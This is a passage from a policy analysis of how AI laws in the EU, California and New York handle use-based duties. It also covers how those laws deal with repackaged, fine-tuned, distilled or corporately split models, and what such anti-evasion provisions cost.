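Governor Newsom gave the best-known argument for use-based rules when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, but not to a small model used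 in a hospital.

Companion chatbots show the strength of this argument. A company could use a mid-sized open-weight model, far below every compute threshold, to build an app that encourages a lonely 14-year-old to self-harm. The company would have no duties under SB 53, but SB 243 would still cover the app because it is a companion chatbot.

Use-based rules also place duties on the company that knows how the system will be used. The developer of a general chatbot can't know whether a customer will rank applicants for a warehouse or a hospital, or what harm mistakes would do. The recruiting company knows both, and it can choose the prompt, test the rankings and decide when a person must check them. Use-based rules also don't become outdated when developers get the same performance from less compute. If a model trained with less compute ranks applicants just as well in 2029, the tool will still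 be high-risk.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom went beyond use-based rules by signing SB 53 along with SB 243. Signing SB 53 is more consistent with the veto than it looks. The bill mostly requires transparency and reporting, and Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models. Adding rules about use would address that objection without dropping rules about models.

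### Where use-based rules are weak

#### Providers describe their own products

If duties depend on a system's intended purpose, its provider has a reason to describe that purpose narrowly. For example, a provider could sell a "CV organizer" whose terms of service forbid using it for hiring decisions, while its advertisements show a ranked list of candidates and promise a new employee within a week.

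The Commission's draft guidelines deal with this example fairly well. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use, and any limit has to be clear and coherent across all the provider's materials. DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may be hard to meet for general-purpose products, many of which are marketed for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. Having a human approve the list would not help either. An analysis on Mondaq notes that, under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's classification, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

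The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. Providers will also classify their own systems. A provider that relies on an exemption, such as the one for preparatory tasks, has to document its reasons and register the system. The authorities can overrule the provider, as Schnurr points out, but they first have to notice the product.

A provider can also describe its product narrowly and honestly. If a company sells a plain document organizer, and an employer uses it to rank job applicants despite the company's clear instructions not to, the employer may become the provider. The law then still holds someone responsible, but the duty to carry out a conformity assessment falls on a business that may never have heard of one.

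#### There are too many companies to watch

A regulator can list the companies that train frontier models, but not everyone who puts a chatbot to a sensitive use. Bertuzzi (2024), in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, doubted that the Commission's AI Office could monitor a potentially massive number of companies that fine-tune models. He expected it to focus on the largest developers and to examine companies further down the chain only after something went wrong. The one-third test has since exempted nearly all fine-tuners from the duties he discussed, but his doubt applies at least as much to the high-risk rules, which also cover wrappers that train nothing.

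National authorities will do much of that work. The EU's July amendments let small companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and a simpler quality management system. California relies partly on lawsuits by injured users, so enforcement does not depend entirely on a regulator finding each app.

Waiting for complaints is tolerable for some harms. If a recruiting tool turns out to disadvantage older applicants, an authority can order the company to correct it, and some applicants can get compensation. These remedies help little if the harm is irreversible.

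#### The wrapper may not know enough

The recruiting company has to show that its tool is accurate and reasonably free of bias, but it may not know what data the developer used to train the chat system. It can learn a lot by testing the tool, for example by submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the rankings. However, it can't find every fault this way or repair the model.

A company whose wrapper involves no training of its own might argue that it doesn't need to know about the training data. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the data-quality rules apply only to testing data if a high-risk system's development does not involve training a model. An authority could reply that the system still depends on a trained model. That reply seems stronger, because otherwise a company could avoid the training-data rules by buying its model from someone else.

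The EU addresses the information problem mainly by making upstream companies share what they know. Providers of general-purpose models must already document each model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it, although developers of most open-source models are exempt. Article 25 adds two duties. When someone turns a finished system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. Anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and help the provider needs.

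The July amendments strengthened both duties by specifying what the original provider must hand over, naming AI models among the things covered by written agreements, and making breaches of either duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

However, an original provider owes no cooperation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives chatbot companies a reason to forbid high-risk uses, since a well-drafted prohibition can keep their product out of the high-risk category and free them from helping anyone who ignores it. Schnurr notes that the duty to make written agreements has no matching exception, so a company that forbids high-risk use might still have to help. The amendments did not resolve this. If the prohibition does excuse the chatbot company, a recruiting company that builds on its chatbot will have all the duties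 but little of the information needed to meet them. The recruiting company would be wise to choose a supplier that accepts recruitment as a use, which may be what legislators wanted.

The written-agreement rule is hard to apply to open-weight models. It exempts free, open-source tools and components but not general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires the developer of a downloadable model to make an agreement with every company that puts the model into a high-risk system, even though the developer doesn't know who has downloaded it. A standard document attached to the licence might be enough, but if a company had an unusual question, nobody would be obliged to answer it promptly.

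An original provider may also not know that another company has changed its system. Schnurr finds that the company making the change has no direct duty to tell the original provider. Companies that sell API access to many customers can hardly monitor every use, so an original provider may not learn that it owes someone help until they ask for it.

#### Some dangers do not belong to one use

Schnurr describes a hospital that runs four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor releases a routine update, already covered by its conformity assessment, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may respond too late, although nobody has changed it.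 Each system still serves its declared purpose, and perhaps no vendor has made a substantial modification. A wrapper that passes its results to other companies' software can cause the same problem.

The most serious weakness of these rules concerns dangers that exist before anyone has chosen a use. If a model can give expert help with making a pathogen, it is dangerous as soon as a thief copies its weights or its developer publishes them. No provider will declare that its product is intended for making pathogens, and it would not make sense to leave testing for this ability to thousands of wrapper companies.

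Purely use-based rules cannot adequately address this problem. The EU addresses it by combining use-based rules with rules for models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. California has a similar combination in separate laws. Under either approach, if a companion app is built on a frontier model, the app's operator or provider must protect its users, and the model's developer must assess what the model could do regardless of who uses it. If the app instead uses a capable model trained with less compute than the threshold, only the duties toward the app's users are certain to apply.

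## Provisions that keep a rule in force after repackaging

Use-based rules can't deal with every danger, so lawmakers also need rules for models that companies can't escape by repackaging a model. An anti-evasion provision keeps a rule in force when somebody copies, modifies, splits or renames a model, product or company. Legislators have tried covering derivatives and distilled models, requiring certain contract terms, and banning circumvention outright. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large AI companies as a whole, so that what a company does to any one model matters less.

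### Copies and modified versions

California's vetoed SB 1047 had an unusually detailed clause. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the term "covered model" for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It then listed four kinds of "covered model derivative":

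- an unmodified copy
- a copy that somebody modified after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy that somebody fine-tuned with at most 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million
- "a copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software"

A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

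Resellers, interfaces and agents all fit somewhere on the list, but selling a derivative would have given a wrapper company no duties. The clause instead extended the original developer's duties. The developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not have released the model if its derivatives posed such a risk. Its written safety protocol would have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications. The duties to be able to shut models down and to report incidents would have covered only derivatives that the developer controlled.

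The $10 million minimum for fine-tuned copies was added late. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed in June did not include it. At the bill's ratio of $100 million for 10^26 operations, $10 million buys about 10^25 operations, so the third item on the list covered only fine-tuning between roughly 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. At the same ratio, the 20-person company that fine-tuned a very large model with 6 × 10^19 operations would have spent about $60.

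If a company removed a model's refusals by editing the weights directly, its copy would have been a derivative under the second item, but if it got the same result with $60 of fine-tuning, its copy would not have qualified under the third. Adding a chat window might have brought the fine-tuned copy under the fourth item, but a court would have had to decide whether a fine-tuned copy is still "a copy". The model's developer would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning, because its protocol had to address all modifications after training, and the bill defined those to include fine-tuning at any price and the removal of safeguards.

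The clause also applied only if the original model was above the threshold. It would not have covered two companies whose training exceeded 10^26 operations only when combined, because the second company would not have started from a covered model and the bill did not clearly add the two amounts together. However, SB 1047 provided a way to detect such projects that its successor lacks. As CSIS points out, it placed duties on companies that rent out computing power as well as on developers. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one.

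### Distilled models

SB 1047's list did not include student models that learned only from another model's answers, because they aren't copies. New York's legislature wrote a separate clause for such models into the RAISE Act in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that frontier models included those above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, as well as any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" with a compute cost above $5 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives the definition of knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

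The clause would have worked well against a large developer that trained a huge model, kept it private and sold only a smaller model distilled from it. It could also cover a model distilled from that smaller one, because a distilled model that cost more than $5 million was itself a frontier model.

The clause would have done little about wrapper companies, because the act's duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that this high cost threshold narrowed the clause's effect. For example, a startup that distilled a single model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act.

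The $5 million minimum could also be hard to apply. The student in the earlier example, which learned partly from text that a much larger teacher wrote, cost around $3 million to train at Heim and Koessler's prices, or about $6 million if the cost of generating the teacher's text counts. The definition may also exclude some students. A student as large as its teacher is not "smaller", and one that picked up only the teacher's knowledge of chemistry might not have "similar or equivalent" capabilities.

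According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March removed the clause, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) contains no replacement. The clause seems to have been removed more to match California's law than because anyone judged distillation harmless.

Lawmakers could also address distillation by changing how they count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system. This would include the teacher model's training when one company trains both the teacher and the student. It might not when a wrapper company buys the teacher's answers through an API, because another company trained the teacher.

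### Duties that travel by contract

California's SB 942, in force since August 2, 2026, requires upstream companies to write a duty into their licences. It covers AI-generated images, video and audio. According to the California Legislature's summary in the 2025 amendment, the law applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The company's main duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), are to offer a free tool for detecting its system's output, give users the option of a visible label, and embed a hidden disclosure in the content.

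Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a covered company that licenses its image generator to a photo-editing startup must require the startup by contract to "maintain the system's capability to include a disclosure". This applies even if the startup has only 20,000 users, which is far too few for the law to cover it directly. If the covered company learns that the startup has modified the system so that it can no longer include a disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the startup must stop using the system. These licensing terms come from the original act. The 2025 amendment postponed the start of the law and added later duties for hosting platforms, large online platforms and device makers.

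The penalties fall mainly on the upstream company, which risks $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A licensee that keeps using the system after losing its licence faces a court order and the government's legal fees, according to Jones Day's *California Enacts AI Transparency Law Requiring Disclosures for AI Content* (2024). According to Orrick's *Navigating the California AI Transparency Act* (2025), it is unclear whether the upstream company is also liable for what happens after the 96 hours.

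This technique suits hidden labels because the wrapper company can comply by leaving a feature alone. It would work less well for risk assessment, because a contractual duty to assess risks wouldn't give a ten-person company the ability to do it.

SB 942's licensing clause has several gaps. The term it requires in licences protects the system's ability to add a disclosure, so a licensee that uses separate software to remove the disclosure from finished images might not breach it. The upstream company must act when it knows of a modification, but the clause does not require it to look for one. The licence may not cover a new image model that a company trains on the licensed system's output. The clause also applies to open licences, but a developer that revokes one can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

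Contracts can also wrongly shift responsibility from developers to their customers. SB 1047 would have voided any term that made customers take on a developer's liability under the bill in exchange for access. Without such a rule, a large developer could accept every legal duty and then use its standard terms to make the wrapper companies that depend on it pay for its violations.

### Bans on circumvention

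The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates "gatekeepers", very large online platforms that exceed thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13, as quoted in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services "in order to circumvent the quantitative thresholds", whether by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means. If a company splits its services anyway, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper. The Commission can also demand information when it suspects such splitting.

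A similar ban on splitting in an AI law would help against a developer that breaks up its own work. California adds together affiliates' revenue but not their computing power, so a developer might try to divide a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations between two subsidiaries. The ban would clearly prohibit this, but it would do little about an ordinary wrapper company, which has split nothing and was never near the computing threshold.

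AI legislation has some partial counterparts to Article 13. SB 1047 required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had arranged their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages. That clause determined who would pay after a violation, whereas Article 13 protects the threshold itself. The U.S. Treasury's investment rule is closer to Article 13 because it covers certain contracts that the parties use to evade it. The EU's rule for developers that exclude the European market has a similar effect, regardless of motive.

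### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, would make many of these clauses unnecessary for large developers. A company above their $1 billion spending threshold would have duties that cover its activities as a whole.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some serious risks don't come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains it. Neither is especially alarming alone, but the agent could use the information in the weaker model. A rule that applies to models one at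 a time may also miss a system in which hundreds of small models work in parallel.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance and medicine. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because their models face new attacks after release and need continuous monitoring.

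The main advantage of company-wide reporting in dealing with repackaging is that nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. A covered company would report at regular intervals on dangerous new abilities in anything it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk. It would therefore gain nothing by renaming a model, distilling it or releasing it in pieces.

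The company could still try to divide its research spending among several legal entities so that none exceeded $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. For instance, corporate law lets courts look behind a sham company, and banking rules treat companies under common control as a group. They add that only a few companies are at the frontier, so an attempt would be obvious. This seems right for a developer with thousands of staff and a billion-dollar computing bill.

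#### A small company with a powerful open-weight model

The $1 billion test doesn't cover a 20-person company that downloads a powerful open-weight model, removes its refusals and sells access. The model's developer may have had to assess its decision to publish the weights if it spends enough to meet the test, but it can't control what the small company does with them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and call it perhaps more concerning than the one about splitting. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate dangerous systems behind the frontier. A second company-based rule could work if only a manageable number of companies built such systems, but they doubt the number would stay manageable. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are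 more confident about heavy public investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defense.

They also argue that the most advanced developers would need special rules even if there were many dangerous smaller systems. That is a good reason for a company-based rule, but it doesn't help with the 20-person company. In its comments on the California working group's draft report, LawAI, a legal research group, favored compute thresholds combined with other measures over developer-level thresholds. That approach might have covered the original model, but probably not the company that altered it.

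#### How later drafts treat wrappers

Ball's later model statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), covers small companies in more detail. It defines anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version, while a company that only offers a system to others is a "deployer". The duty to publish a safety framework still applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, have spent $1 billion over three years. But a developer of any size whose language model is designed mainly for children must publish a description of how the model should behave. This duty would apply to a startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model as a children's tutor, but apparently not to one that only writes instructions for someone else's model, even if children could not tell the two products apart.

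In lawsuits, the draft would also have courts consider who had "material control" over a system, meaning both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify it in the situation that caused the harm. A company that runs an altered model on its own servers would usually have that control. The provision creates no new right to sue, so it would help only victims who already had a claim.

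The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Obernolte dated July 22, combines the two approaches. Its heavier duties would apply to a company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This test would handle the case of the bank with $10 billion in revenue that fine-tunes a very large model better than the states' revenue test does, because the bank would not be a large frontier developer unless it also met the spending threshold.

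The bill also requires developers to consider repackaging in advance. Releasing a model's weights or enabling customers to fine-tune it can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report. A developer could not rely on its report about a chatbot if it gave outsiders the means to alter the underlying model.

### How the techniques compare

The table assumes that a large American developer trained the original model above the relevant threshold, and that the wrapper company is small and independent.

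| Kind of repackaging | Derivatives clause in SB 1047 | Distillation clause in the original RAISE Act | Licence terms like SB 942's | Ban on splitting like the Digital Markets Act's | Company-based rule at $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reseller or router | Developer has duties | No effect | Reseller must preserve the feature | No effect | Developer has duties |
| 2. Interface | Developer has duties | No effect | Wrapper must preserve the feature | No effect | Developer has duties |
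| 3. Agent | Developer has duties, except for harm to which the model did not materially contribute | No effect | Wrapper must preserve the feature | No effect | Developer has duties |
| 4. Lightly fine-tuned open-weight model | Doubtful if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or less | No effect | Hard to enforce | No effect | Developer has duties, but no control over the copy |
| 5. Heavily retrained open-weight model | Wrapper becomes a developer at 3 × 10^25 operations if the cost exceeds $10 million | No effect | Hard to enforce | Only if one company deliberately divided the work | Wrapper has no duties unless it spends $1 billion |
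| 6. Distilled model | Student not covered | Student covered above $5 million, but a small company has no duties | Probably not covered | Only if a developer used a separate company to avoid the rule | Wrapper has no duties unless it spends $1 billion |

The techniques work best for resellers, interfaces and agents, where the upstream developer usually still controls the model and the problem was already smallest. They work worst for lightly fine-tuned open-weight models, and such fine-tuning is also the cheapest way to remove safeguards. A derivatives clause without the $10 million minimum would cover these models, but under SB 1047's design the original developer would still bear the duty.

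Lawmakers could combine techniques. For example, a distillation clause closes a gap that a derivatives clause leaves, and contract terms can preserve simple safeguards in products that run through an API. But regulators can enforce most of these clauses only if they know which model a product came from, which is one argument for an AI bill of materials.

### What these provisions cost

#### Uncertainty for small companies

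Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them. It probably doesn't cover the 20-person company, but the company may have to pay a lawyer to confirm that.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer closely resembles Illinois's, so it leaves the same doubt about whose compute counts. Unlike the state laws, it would let the government seek penalties from any frontier developer, not just large ones. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Given that risk, a startup could reasonably decide not to fine-tune a very large model at all.

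A minimum cost avoids this problem. A company that has spent $60 on fine-tuning knows it is below a $10 million minimum. But the minimum also exempts a company that spent $60 removing safeguards. A test based on whether a company significantly weakened safeguards would cover that company, but honest companies would then have to evaluate their models to know whether it covered them too. That uncertainty seems worth accepting for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons, if the test applies only to those models.

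#### Duties that nobody can perform well

An interface company can't shut down a model on somebody else's servers or describe how the developer trained it. SB 1047 avoided that problem by leaving its duties with the original developer, which then had to consider copies of the model it might never see.

New York ran into the same difficulty with incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Hochul described an agreement with legislators on this point. If an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's report may explain the limits of what the developer knows about the incident. This is fair to the developer, but the state may then learn little more than that something went wrong. Requiring the company that modified the model to keep records and answer questions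 would make sense, even if it has no other duties.

#### Developers that restrict access

A developer that is responsible for derivatives of its model has a reason to allow fewer of them. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million. The developer's safest course would often have been to keep the weights private and monitor customers through an API.

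That might be the right outcome for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. For most other models, it would hurt wrapper companies that need to run a model on their own machines, such as a hospital supplier that can't send patients' records to an outside server. Some might switch to Chinese open-weight models.

Contract terms can also make access to an AI system less reliable. Under SB 942, a startup could lose the image generator behind its only product within four days of its supplier discovering a forbidden modification. The revocation clause makes no exception for a software update that breaks the hidden label by accident, although the deadline is harder to defend in that case than for a deliberate change.

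#### Proving why a company did something

Article 13's ban on splitting services applies when a company acts "in order to circumvent" the thresholds. AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons for most of the choices that keep them outside a rule. For example, retraining a downloaded model costs a company far less than training its own, and may also keep it below a compute threshold. A regulator would struggle to prove that the threshold was the reason unless somebody had written that down. SB 1047's clause on corporate structure would have been even harder to use, because a court would have had to find both an improper purpose and a harmful effect.

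Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that evasion would be obvious depends on there being few companies to watch, so it doesn't apply to thousands of wrappers. Lawmakers can make the purpose behind a corporate structure matter less by letting a regulator designate a company or model directly, as the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act both do. They can also require affiliates' spending to be counted together, whatever the reason for the structure.

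Automatic rules can also burden companies that never tried to evade them. Ball's draft, for example, treats a 25% voting stake as control. If a large AI developer bought that stake in a ten-person startup that fine-tunes models for dentists, the startup could have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.
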